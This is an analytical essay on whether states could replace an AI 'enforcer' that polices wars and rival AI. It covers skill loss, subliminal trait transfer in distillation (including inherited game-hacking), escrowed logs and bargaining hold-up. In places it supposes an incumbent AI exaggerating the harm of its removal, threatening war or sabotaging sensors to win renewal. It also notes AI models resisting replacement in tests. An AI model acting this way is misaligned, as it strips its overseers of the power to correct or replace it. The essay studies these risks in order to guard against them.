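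In simulations of 100 people, a small improvement in the AI can make people much less capable. Their average skill stays above 0.80 as long as the AI's capability is below 0.80, but it falls to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold for this drop at about 0.85, although it ranges from 0.82 to 0.92 under other settings.

The simulations behind these results depend on many assumptions, including that the AI can do about 70 percent of the tasks, fails 5 percent of the time and never improves. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single measured decline, which cannot show whether skill collapses at a threshold. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, with internet use standing in for delegation. The fit was good, but they acknowledge that it doesn't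 establish causation, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

An enforcer that is better than any human expert would be above every estimate of the threshold, so the exact value hardly matters. In the model, people would then delegate more and more until they had delegated everything, and they would gradually lose their skill. This result depends on the assumption that people delegate whenever the AI is better. The states could make that assumption false by requiring people to keep doing some of the work.

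Park and colleagues also suggest that society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation. That seems too strong, because recovery time in their model fell from about 78 units to 28 when they raised ε from 0.01 to 0.25. Recovery time therefore depends a good deal on how much training and documentation survives. But even a few years would be far too long for states whose enforcer stopped tomorrow.

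One of the four declines comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that pointed out suspicious growths, and their doctors then did some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards, a relative fall of 21 percent.

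So these doctors did worse without AI than they had before they ever used it. The same pattern appears on a much larger scale in the earlier assumption that a lapse would leave the states worse off than if they had never had an enforcer.

The study doesn't prove that the AI caused the decline. It was observational, the two groups of patients differed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period, 1,382 in total, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired. Three months is too short to show whether the decline would continue, and the study didn't test how quickly the doctors would recover if the tool were taken away.

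### States that disarm

A government that trusts the enforcer to stop every invasion has little reason to pay for a large army. It might cut the defence budget in year three, and by year six its experienced officers could have retired and its weapons factories could have closed. Each cut is sensible as long as enforcement continues. But the cuts make a lapse in enforcement much more dangerous for that country, even though they don't make a replacement enforcer less capable.

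Disarmament can also change the vote. Suppose that in year one, 20 of the 40 states could tolerate a lapse, which is more than the 14 needed to end the mandate. If eight of them disarm and can no longer tolerate a lapse, only 12 are left. The threat to end the mandate has largely disappeared, even though neither the enforcer nor the voting rule has changed.

The danger of letting the enforcer's mandate lapse depends on how evenly states disarm. If all forty gave up their armies, none could invade a neighbour immediately after a lapse, and the main worry would be who could rearm fastest. If 39 disarmed and one didn't, the lapse would be dangerous immediately. A state that keeps its army therefore protects itself but makes a lapse more dangerous for its neighbours.

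*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a related spiral. Companies and armed forces adopt AI because they would fall behind without it, people lose the skills they would need to take back control, and switching the AI off becomes too disruptive. Each step looks reasonable at the time. The forty states would become similarly dependent for a different reason, because they would give up their defences when they felt safe.

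This argument is based on incentives, and there is no direct evidence of how far states would disarm under an AI enforcer. Cautious governments might keep their armies because the mandate could expire, but only if they take the expiry date seriously. If they expect renewal, they will disarm, and once they have disarmed they will have to renew. The expectation of renewal could therefore be self-fulfilling, even if the enforcer turned out to be mediocre.

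### Would better AI make replacements cheaper?

An optimist could reply that AI improves too quickly for any incumbent to keep its advantage for ten years. The benchmark scores that Park and colleagues collected support this. Across four professional tests, GPT-4 averaged 86 percent of expert human performance in March 2023. By mid-2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, from two competing companies, had both reached 94 percent. If enforcers improved like that, a ten-year-old one would be obsolete, and several companies could offer something better.

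Better AI would also make it easier to switch enforcers. A new system might learn to operate the incumbent's equipment in days, decipher data that only the incumbent had been able to use, and do the work of inspectors who had lost their skills. The states would still depend on AI, but not on one particular system. Better AI would help less with disarmament, because an aggressor could use the same technology to rearm.

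The optimist's argument that progress will produce a replacement fails when the enforcer's job is to prevent comparable systems, because it would stop anyone from building one. If the limit on other AI systems is fixed, they will improve until they reach it and then stop. If the limit rises as the enforcer improves, they will remain behind.

If the states waited until the mandate ended to build a replacement, nobody would enforce the ban in the meantime. Whatever made the replacement easy to build would also make it easy to build a dangerous rival. If the replacement took three months, the rival might take less, because its makers could skip the safety tests. Faster progress could therefore shorten the lapse in enforcement but make each day of it more dangerous.

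The replacement would also be new and unproven. Cheaper engineering alone would not give the states the near-certainty they need before dismissing a mediocre incumbent. They would need to let someone build and test the successor while the incumbent was still in office, which means exempting the successor from the ban and deciding who, other than the incumbent, may approve it.

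## What does the incumbent know that nobody else knows?

Suppose the forty states exempt one company from the ban, and the company builds a successor as capable as the incumbent. The successor would still lack the incumbent's ten years of experience in forty countries. How much this matters depends on what the incumbent has learned and whether anyone can pass it on.

Records and credentials are the easiest to pass on. The incumbent could hand over its inspection logs, the map of its sensors, and the keys that command its robots in a day. Methods take more work, because somebody has to write down how to inspect a data centre, which readings to take first, and what to do when two of them conflict.

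The incumbent's judgement is harder to pass on to a successor. After watching thousands of troop movements, the incumbent may have become good at telling an exercise from an invasion. That skill may exist only in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can recover the skill by reading them. The incumbent may also have earned the trust of the governments it polices, which isn't stored in any file.

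### What weapons designers could not write down

Human experts have the same difficulty with judgement. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie draws on interviews he and Graham Spinardi held with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. He distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols, from tacit knowledge, which they have not put into words and perhaps cannot. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, since most people can do it but few could explain how.

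The designers' computer programs ran up to a million lines but left out important parts of the physics. The designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the force of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers knew which parts of a program to trust and which small changes in production would matter. One tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers who already knew the physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

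A stolen design was therefore less useful than one might expect. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Their lack of tacit knowledge was only part of the reason, since a country devastated by war also had to produce the plutonium.

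The United States later had trouble repeating its own work. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) needed more of it to refurbish the warheads. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit office, NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the expert staff had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

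NNSA identified this as one of the programme's highest risks in 2000. It considered an easier substitute but dropped it, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In March 2007 it found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready while it waited.

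NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it attributed the trouble to the normal difficulty of starting production from scratch, though it admitted that the loss of experienced staff had made this harder. Management was also to blame. The new factory opened about a year late, and the agency used the pilot plant less than planned. The Center argued that such failures mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The $69 million therefore overstates what the lost knowledge alone cost.

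*Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the pro-disarmament group NukeWatch, summarises how the Los Alamos laboratory solved the problem and highlights an impurity. A written recipe could easily omit that detail, because the people writing it might not know that it matters.

### A copy is the incumbent again

An AI enforcer's judgement need not be lost the way a weapons designer's can be at retirement. The states could copy the enforcer's parameters exactly and keep the copy for as long as they liked. If a fire destroyed the incumbent's computers, the copy could take over with all its experience.

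But the copy would have all the incumbent's faults. It would help the states if the incumbent broke down, but not if they had come to distrust it. If they wanted to dismiss the incumbent for raising false alarms, for example, the copy would raise the same ones.

They could instead train a different system on the incumbent's outputs, such as its reports and decisions. AI developers call this distillation, with the incumbent as the teacher and the new system as the student. The student could learn some of the teacher's judgement without anyone writing it down, but it could also learn things nobody meant to teach it.

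Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, train a student model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. It sometimes answers cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

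In these experiments the student and teacher had to come from the same base model, the general model that developers adapt for particular purposes. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, for example. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* as showing that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher produces moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. If both started from the same parameters, the student can also pick up the teacher's other traits.

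An enforcer's love of owls would be harmless, but Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that more worrying traits can also pass from teacher to student. They made a teacher cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game. Students trained only on the teacher's number lists tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students did so 23.5 percent of the time for women's names and never for men's. An enforcer could similarly pass on a rule it follows only in rare circumstances, such as going easy on one country, and testers who never created those circumstances would miss it.

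The trait can also last through many rounds of training. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained a chain of ten students, each on its predecessor's numbers. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about animals. The first students did so in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The researchers had picked two of their three teachers because an unusually large share of their number lists passed the filter, so the trait might fade faster in other chains.

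This would not necessarily happen to an enforcer. Nief and colleagues found that the effect appeared only with LoRA, a method that saves computing power by training a small add-on, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's parameters. The experiments by Dubiński, Vo and their colleagues also used LoRA. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In one test, students mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of answers when they had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9 percent when they had none. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent.

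Because the effect depends on context, it is less reliable, but an inherited trait is also easier to miss. When Vo and colleagues removed the usual system prompt, their tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, yet measurements inside the models still showed a shift toward their teachers on every question. A successor could therefore pass its tests and then behave differently in office, where its instructions might be closer to those it had in training.

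### Can a successor learn the job without the faults?

The obvious precaution is to build the successor from a different base model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base improved at counting letters from 27.3 percent to as much as 59.8 percent. A student from a different base gained almost nothing, although it reached 80.9 percent when the researchers taught it to count letters directly.

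Some risk remains even if the successor is built on an unrelated base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization (2026)* reports that hidden effects can pass between different models through preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Researchers produced these effects by selecting pairs from a larger collection. An incumbent that chose which of its past decisions to show its successor could do the same.

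The precaution may also make the successor worse at its job. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better? (2026)* found that teachers from distant model families often produced weaker students, but found no simple rule for matching teachers with students. The states might therefore have to accept a less able successor to be more confident that it is not effectively the same system as the incumbent.

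Another remedy is to find the inherited trait and remove it. Testing for the incumbent's known faults may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning (2026)* found that a trait in the teacher can appear as a different trait in the student. Egan and colleagues offer a method that doesn't require anyone to know the trait in advance. They have one teacher produce several datasets about different tasks, and train a separate copy of the base model on each. The skills that the copies learn vary with the task, but the hidden trait should affect them all in much the same way. For each direction in which the parameters could change, the researchers measure

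inconsistency = variance ÷ mean²

across the copies. If a trait moves three copies by 9, 10 and 11 units, its inconsistency is about 0.007. If a skill moves them by 5, 30 and 55, its inconsistency is about 0.46, even though its average effect is three times as large. The method picks out the consistent change, which researchers can exaggerate to see what it does, or remove. In tests on animal preferences, it recovered the trait and suppressed it with almost no loss of performance.

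This works only if the trait is unnecessary for the tasks. A love of owls has nothing to do with arithmetic, but an enforcer's excessive suspicion is hard to separate from its ability to detect invasions, so removing the suspicion might damage that ability.

A successor could inherit the incumbent's suspicion even without a hidden channel. If the incumbent had labelled harmless exercises as invasions, a successor trained on those labels would learn to make the same mistake, whatever its base model. It would be safer to train the successor on the raw evidence and what happened next. If the incumbent took no action and the troops went home, the movement was probably harmless. But if the incumbent stopped the troops at the border, nobody could tell from the records whether they would have crossed, and those are the cases in which its judgement mattered most.

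People might be able to extract some of that judgement in a form they could inspect. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)*, researchers tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas they had found inside AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. On one idea, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the teaching and two of another four afterwards. This is encouraging but very slight evidence, and it comes from a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

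### Trust does not come with the files

In Neyman's example, the night watchman warns Russia that an invasion of Poland would fail. The warning prevents a war only if Russia believes it. Most governments would believe such a warning after ten years in which every one proved correct. An equally capable successor would have no such record, so some government might test it with a small incursion. The successor might then have to use force where the incumbent could have relied on a warning.

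The incumbent could vouch for its successor, but its word would mean little to states that had dismissed it out of distrust. The states could make trust easier to transfer by sending warnings in the treaty organisation's name and having all forty commit to backing them. Governments would then have reasons to take a warning seriously whichever system produced it.

Replacing a bad incumbent would sacrifice less trust. If half its alarms were false, governments would already doubt its warnings, and a newcomer might soon do better. Lost trust is therefore a stronger reason to keep an excellent enforcer than a mediocre one.

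### Who can say how dangerous a lapse would be?

Before the states risk a lapse, they need to know how much harm it would do. The incumbent has spent ten years watching armies and data centres, so it is the best-informed source, but its own future depends on the answer.

On the scale used earlier, this estimate alone can decide the vote. If the incumbent is worth 60 and the replacement has a 90 percent chance of working, the states should keep the incumbent when a lapse is worth −1,000 but replace it when a lapse is worth −100. The answer changes at −165. An incumbent could therefore be completely honest about its own failures and still secure renewal by exaggerating the harm its absence would do.

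The incumbent might exaggerate the danger of letting its mandate lapse without meaning to. Its successes are mostly things that didn't happen. If it shut down 12 secret AI projects last year, even an honest incumbent would have to guess how many would have failed anyway, and how many more people would have tried without an enforcer. If it raised false alarms because it overestimated threats, it would probably overestimate the danger of a lapse for the same reason.

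People who maintain nuclear weapons face a similar conflict of interest. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, senior managers at two American weapons laboratories say that confidence in the stockpile rests on the judgement of the weapons scientists. Those scientists also have an interest in how much the country thinks it needs them. According to NukeWatch, people used the loss of expertise in making Fogbank, a warhead material, to argue for designing new warheads, although the US nuclear weapons agency restarted production.

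Outsiders could still check some of the agency's claims. GAO's auditors read project plans, questioned officials and visited the plants, and reached a less favorable conclusion than NNSA. Competitors can help too. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that his best source on the faults of a project at the Livermore laboratory was its rival, Los Alamos. But rivals have their own interests and can be mistaken, as when Livermore scientists wrongly concluded that a Los Alamos warhead was unsafe.

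The forty states also know things the incumbent doesn't. Each government can study how long its own army would hold out, and it knows better than any surveillance system whether it intends to invade a neighbour, though it may not say so. The states depend on the incumbent most for information about hidden AI projects, so an independent source would help them most there.

### Logs in escrow and sensors of one's own

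The states could require the incumbent, throughout its term, to regularly deposit its logs, sensor maps and keys in escrow with an independent custodian, who would release them to a successor. The incumbent could then no longer make itself indispensable by withholding records. Internet registries similarly deposit their data with outside agents.

Work also has to be documented continuously, because the people who understood it may have left by the time anyone needs the records. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made plutonium cores for American warheads, documented its work from 1952 to 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes the hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures that survive in a vault in Denver. An AI enforcer could record far more with almost no effort. But its written explanations might not match how it actually made its decisions,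 and a successor could not acquire all its judgement by reading them.

Escrowed logs would also contain only the incumbent's version of events. To check them, the states would need satellites and data-centre monitors that reported directly to them. If the incumbent recorded forty tanks near a border, the states' own images should show the same number. MacKenzie, writing about computer-related accidents, cites evidence that independent data collection itself makes systems safer, especially when it covers near misses as well as disasters. For an enforcer, near misses would include false alarms. Independent sensors could show how often those occurred, but not what would have happened without an enforcer.

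The main objection to wider access is that it would help people evade enforcement. The builders of a secret data centre could learn what to avoid from a log that explains how the incumbent found the last one. Evading an enforcer takes much less knowledge than replacing one, so the Soviet experience with Fuchs's design, where documents alone did not produce a bomb quickly, offers little reassurance. A successor would need the whole sensor map and the judgement to use it, while somebody hiding a data centre might need only one gap in the map.

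A leak of the parameters would be even worse. Fuchs could not hand over the designers' judgement, but a thief who copied the enforcer's parameters would have its judgement too. The thief could run the copy in private and test ways of hiding from it until one worked. Any backup of the parameters therefore needs much stricter protection than the logs.

The danger from the logs depends on who reads them and when. A successor needs the current sensor map only at the handover, so the custodian could keep it sealed until then. The states could also split the key so that no single custodian or government could open the deposit. These measures answer most of the objection, but delegates can't use sealed records when deciding how to vote.

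The delegates need some evidence before they decide on renewal, but they represent the governments that the enforcer polices. A state planning an invasion would benefit from having its inspector read the logs. A small team of auditors could instead check a random sample of closed cases against the states' own sensors and report only the error rates. The auditors could still leak information, but the risk would be much smaller than if forty delegations had full access.

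The objection is weakest against independent sensors, because they would reveal nothing about the incumbent's methods and an evader would have to hide from them too.

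## Who gains power when a lapse would be dangerous?

The forty states would negotiate the terms of the mandate as well as decide whether to renew it. The company that runs the enforcer might want a higher fee, and some states might want different rules. Anyone whose agreement is needed for renewal can ask for something in return, and can ask for more if a lapse would be dangerous. Economists call it hold-up when someone uses a partner's dependence to get better terms after the partner has committed.

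### What each side gets if talks fail

The disagreement point is what each side gets if negotiations fail. It affects the outcome even when negotiations succeed, because neither side has any reason to accept less than it would get without a deal.

On the scale used earlier, a good incumbent is worth 100 to the states and a lapse is worth −1,000. Suppose the incumbent gets 0 if talks fail, and every concession costs the states exactly as much as it benefits the incumbent. Renewal is then worth 1,100 more than failure. If the two sides split that gain equally, the incumbent gets 550 and the states end up at

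−1,000 + 550 = −450

The states were at 0 before they had an enforcer, so they are now much worse off, even though the enforcer does its job well. They would still be right to accept, because −450 is far better than −1,000.

Now suppose that if renewal failed, a proven replacement would take over, worth 85 after the switching cost. Renewal is then worth 15 more than replacement, and an equal split of that gain leaves the states at 85 + 7.5 = 92.5. The states keep the same incumbent in both cases, but having a replacement available improves their position by 542.5.

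An equal split is only an assumption. A tougher incumbent might take the whole gain, which would push the states down to their disagreement point:

| What happens if talks fail | States' result after an equal split | States' result if the incumbent takes the whole gain |
|---|---|---|
| A lapse worth −1,000 | −450 | −1,000 |
| A lapse worth −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A proven replacement worth 85 | 92.5 | 85 |

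The company operating the incumbent may also lose from a lapse, perhaps because it would go bankrupt. If it would lose 200, an equal split would leave the states at −350 instead of −450. That helps the states, but far less than a replacement would.

One reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* observed that countries now negotiate with war as the last resort. An enforcer that bans war therefore changes what they can fall back on in every dispute. The reader thought existing property rights without war might be a reasonable fallback on Earth, but warned that major powers could reject any fallback that left them worse off than they would be without the night watchman.

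### Take it or leave it

An incumbent is most likely to take the whole gain if it writes the proposal and the states can only accept or reject it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models votes of this kind. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget and wants the largest one that will pass. This official is called the agenda setter. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a level already set by law.

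Suppose the deciding voter would like to spend $100 per person, and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $80, the voter will accept any budget up to $120. If the fallback is $40, the limit rises to $160. If it is zero, the limit is $200, so the official can get twice what the voter wants because the alternative is to have no schools.

Voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them, because that money keeps the schools open after a no vote and weakens the official's threat.

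Romer and Rosenthal applied the idea to sunset laws, under which government programmes expire unless legislators renew them. The US Congress was considering a bill to make it reauthorise programmes at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this could increase an agency's power if most legislators would not accept its budget falling to zero. They were speculating beyond their formal model, and they thought careful review by legislators could prevent the problem. But if the forty states added an expiry date to control the incumbent and couldn't tolerate a lapse, they could give the incumbent a chance to ask for more at every renewal.

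The states could remove some of this power by writing the renewal terms themselves. An enforcer that accepted any mandate they approved could not hold out for better terms, but the operating company still could if it could refuse to continue under the new mandate.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts were a good test of the model. They needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which depended on what each had spent in 1916. By the 1970s, some districts could run their schools after a no vote and others could not, for reasons that had little to do with what current voters wanted.

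In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per student to stay open. Officials whose fallback was just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher than officials whose fallback was just above it. This is good evidence that a bad fallback gives the proposer power, although the effect was much smaller than the doubling in the simple example.

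Voters rejected the first proposal in 42 of the 111 districts. Sixteen of those districts put the same budget to a second vote, and three asked for slightly more. All 42 eventually passed a budget, though four needed four attempts. In some districts, the number of no votes fell even though turnout rose considerably. Ladha and colleagues took this as a hint that some people changed their votes as closure approached.

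Schools in Lincoln County shut for two weeks in September 1983, until voters passed a tax levy, according to Education Week's *States News Roundup* (1983). *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, an analysis of votes from 1981 to 1986, found that large districts used the implicit threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

Voters also seem to have believed that the fallback was worse than it was. Oregon gave districts an average of $229 per student, whether or not voters approved the local budget. Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved as if these grants didn't exist. If voters had known about them, nearly every district would have been above the threshold, and officials would have lost the extra 14.3 percent. If people overestimate the harm from a lapse, that could likewise help an incumbent obtain better terms as well as renewal.

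In May 1987, 56 percent of Oregon voters approved a "safety net" that let school districts keep collecting the last amount voters had approved, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. By late September, 37 districts had fallen back on it, the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987). Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter* (2017) used the change to test the theory again and found, as the theory predicts, that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to use a bad fallback to win approval for large budgets.

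Renewing an enforcer's mandate would differ from a school vote in several ways, and nobody can calculate from the Oregon case how much an incumbent enforcer could extract. But Oregon's safety net weakened officials by making a no vote less harmful, without changing who wrote the proposals or how ambitious those officials were.

### Who can use the deadline?

If the incumbent wanted something, such as more computing power or a longer term, it could use the deadline to press for it. Some AI models have acted to avoid being replaced in tests, so the states could not assume that an enforcer would be indifferent to renewal. An incumbent that helped draft its own mandate would be in much the same position as the Oregon superintendents.

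The company or government that built or operates the enforcer may have more opportunities to gain power. It could control the enforcer's updates, repairs and expert staff, and ask the states for a higher fee in year ten. The owner of Airwave, the radio network used by Britain's emergency services, similarly made very high profits while the network's replacement was delayed. Worse, the operator could demand that its own research be exempt from the ban on dangerous AI, which could let it build something the enforcer couldn't stop.

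The states might respond by seizing the operator's computers. This would give them a better fallback in the negotiations only if they could then run the enforcer without the operator's staff, and the operator would know whether they could.

Finally, members of the renewing body can use the deadline to win concessions if the others cannot renew without them. Under the two-thirds rule, any 14 states acting together can block renewal. Suppose 14 states with strong armies value a lapse at −50, the other 26 value it at −1,000, and each group negotiates as one. Renewal is worth 100 to each group, so the total gain from renewing is 150 + 1,100 = 1,250. If the groups split that gain equally, the strong states end up at 575 and the weak ones at −375.

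If both groups valued a lapse at −1,000, each would end up at 100 and neither would pay the other anything. The weaker states can also block renewal if 14 of them vote together, so the strong states' power comes from having less to lose from a lapse.

### How Syria's aid mandate shrank

A United Nations mandate to deliver aid to Syria shows how this can happen over several renewals. In July 2014, the Security Council unanimously allowed UN agencies to bring in aid through four border crossings from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan without the Syrian government's consent. Each renewal needed nine of the council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

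The first three renewals were unanimous. Russia and China then began to abstain, arguing that the arrangement was an exceptional measure and that aid should go through territory held by the Syrian government. According to Security Council Report's *August 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020), two rival drafts failed in December 2019, and the following month the council renewed the mandate for six months instead of 12 and dropped two of the four crossings. In July 2020, four more drafts failed before the council agreed to keep a single crossing, Bab al-Hawa on the Turkish border, for a year.

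The United Kingdom and the United States thought the January 2020 terms were inadequate, and either could have vetoed them, but both abstained because a veto would have left no crossings open. Russia had the same veto power but could use it more freely because it was less worried about a lapse. In July, South Africa and Viet Nam voted for both of Russia's failed drafts. Security Council Report took these votes to mean that they would support any text that renewed the mandate.

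These concessions made aid harder to deliver. The United Nations (2020) reported that aid for people previously supplied through the other Turkish crossing now had to travel farther and pass between areas controlled by different forces. The remaining crossing had already been operating at high capacity.

Still, the bargaining was not entirely one-sided. After the 2021 renewal, one council member said privately that "every country got something it wanted", according to Security Council Report's *August 2021 Monthly Forecast* (2021).

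The Security Council's mandate for cross-border aid to north-west Syria expired on 10 July 2023. Until then, about 85 percent of the aid trucked there from Turkey had passed through Bab al-Hawa (Security Council Report, 2023). Brazil and Switzerland had proposed renewing the mandate for 12 months, then nine, while Russia insisted on six. On 11 July, thirteen members voted for the nine-month draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia's own draft received two votes in favour, with three against and ten abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Rejects Two Draft Resolutions Aimed at Renewing Cross-Border Humanitarian Operations*). Russia had also ruled out a brief extension to allow more talks, according to PBS's *UN ends aid to northwest Syria from Turkey*.

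Thirteen members therefore declined terms that would have kept the crossing open for another six months. France explained that a six-month renewal would have caused uncertainty in midwinter. Some members may also have expected another round of talks, because Russia's earlier vetoes had led to new drafts and eventually to agreement. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) says the sudden end surprised many people. Repeated brinkmanship can cause a lapse that most participants wanted to avoid, a danger the bargaining model misses because it assumes that each side knows what the other will accept.

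Two days after the vote, Syria's government gave the UN permission to use the crossing for six months. It demanded that the UN have no contact with groups the government called terrorist, and that the Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent supervise aid distribution. The UN's humanitarian office accepted the permission as a legal basis for deliveries but objected to the conditions, partly because neither organisation was present in the north-west.

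The lapse gave the Syrian government control over something that the council had deliberately arranged without its consent. If the enforcer's mandate lapsed, a state with a strong army could gain similarly by offering to protect its neighbours on its own terms. Such a state would have little reason to compromise on renewal.

Russia may have been sincere. It said the mandate violated Syria's sovereignty and that aid could reach people in other ways, including through two crossings that Syria had opened after an earthquake in February. But a member that sincerely considers a lapse tolerable has the same bargaining power as one that uses the deadline cynically.

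### The reverse veto

An open-ended mandate would have deprived Russia of its recurring deadlines, but it would have been harder to end. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) explains that a permanent member can veto a resolution that would end an earlier one, which lawyers call a "reverse veto". A UN measure with no end date can therefore stay in force after most of the council wants to end it, and members who foresee this may refuse to adopt it.

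Suppose the enforcer has an open-ended mandate, its value has fallen to 60, and the states could switch to a proven replacement worth 85 after the switching cost. A state that can block the change could demand up to 25 for its consent. If the mandate instead expires and there is no replacement, a state that can block renewal could demand up to 1,060, the difference between 60 and the −1,000 value of a lapse.

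An open-ended mandate therefore exposes the states to much less hold-up when the incumbent is mediocre. This advantage disappears if the incumbent is disastrous. If the incumbent were worth −900, the switch would be worth 985 to the states, and a state with a reverse veto could demand nearly all of that.

The Security Council tried another approach in its 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, which provided for lifting earlier sanctions in return for limits on the programme. Any of the seven countries in the deal could notify the council that it believed another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to block that vote, but not to stop the sanctions from returning.

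Galbraith calls this a "trigger termination". Its effects depend on who can pull the trigger, what standard they must apply, and how long the termination takes. She points out that a trigger can make states more willing to adopt a measure, because they can get out of it later, but it also gives whoever holds the trigger more bargaining power afterwards. She thinks most future triggers should be harder to pull than the one in the Iran resolution.

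That advice applies even more strongly to an enforcer without a replacement. If the Iran deal broke down, the council would return to sanctions it had used before. If any one of the forty states could end the enforcer's mandate by declaring that the enforcer had performed badly, each could threaten to do so to win concessions, without waiting for year ten.

### A warning can work as well as a threat

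Suppose that at the start of year ten, the incumbent tells the states that it will allow a war unless they renew its mandate. Now suppose it instead honestly forecasts that a war will probably follow a lapse. If the delegates believe the incumbent, they face the same choice in both cases, between renewal and −1,000, so they will probably vote the same way.

An honest enforcer may also ask for more power than the states want to give. Romer and Rosenthal note that a superintendent who proposes a very large budget may sincerely believe that the community needs it. The enforcer might similarly conclude that it has to read everyone's private messages to prevent bioterrorism, and recommend adding that power to its new mandate. If the loss of privacy made renewal worth 200 less to the states, its value would fall to −100. They would still accept if their only alternative was a lapse, even though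 no one had threatened them.

Threats can still do more harm. An incumbent willing to sabotage the sensors on its last day could lower the value of a lapse from −1,000 to −1,500, and an equal split would then leave the states at −700 instead of −450. Rules against threats and sabotage are therefore useful, even though they can't improve the original fallback of −1,000.

### What if the enforcer wants nothing?

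Engineers could build an enforcer that does not care whether it stays in office and asks for nothing in return for continuing. The states would then keep the full 100 instead of ending up at −450, which is a good reason to try to build one.

However, an enforcer without ambitions can still make mistakes, such as raising false alarms. If the states could not replace it, they would have to put up with these mistakes, even though the enforcer gained nothing from them.

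The operator of a perfectly selfless enforcer might still have ambitions. It could charge the states for the system, and charge more for a better one, because they would lose more by giving it up. Public ownership might remove the profit motive, but the states would then have to agree on which government controlled the operator, and that government could make demands of its own.

States that can block renewal would also keep their power, because the enforcer's design doesn't change what they want. Suppose the operator and one state with a veto would each get 0 if talks failed, and that the state doesn't otherwise care whether the mandate is renewed. If the operator, that state and the remaining states split the gain of 1,100 equally three ways, the remaining states would end up with about −633, even though the enforcer itself took none of the gain.

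## What happened when real incumbents seemed irreplaceable?

Governments have often depended on a company, an army or a hired force they could not easily replace. Airwave, the radio network of Britain's emergency services, comes closest to the bargaining model because its fixed-term contract ran out before a replacement was ready.

### Airwave: a fixed term with nothing to follow it

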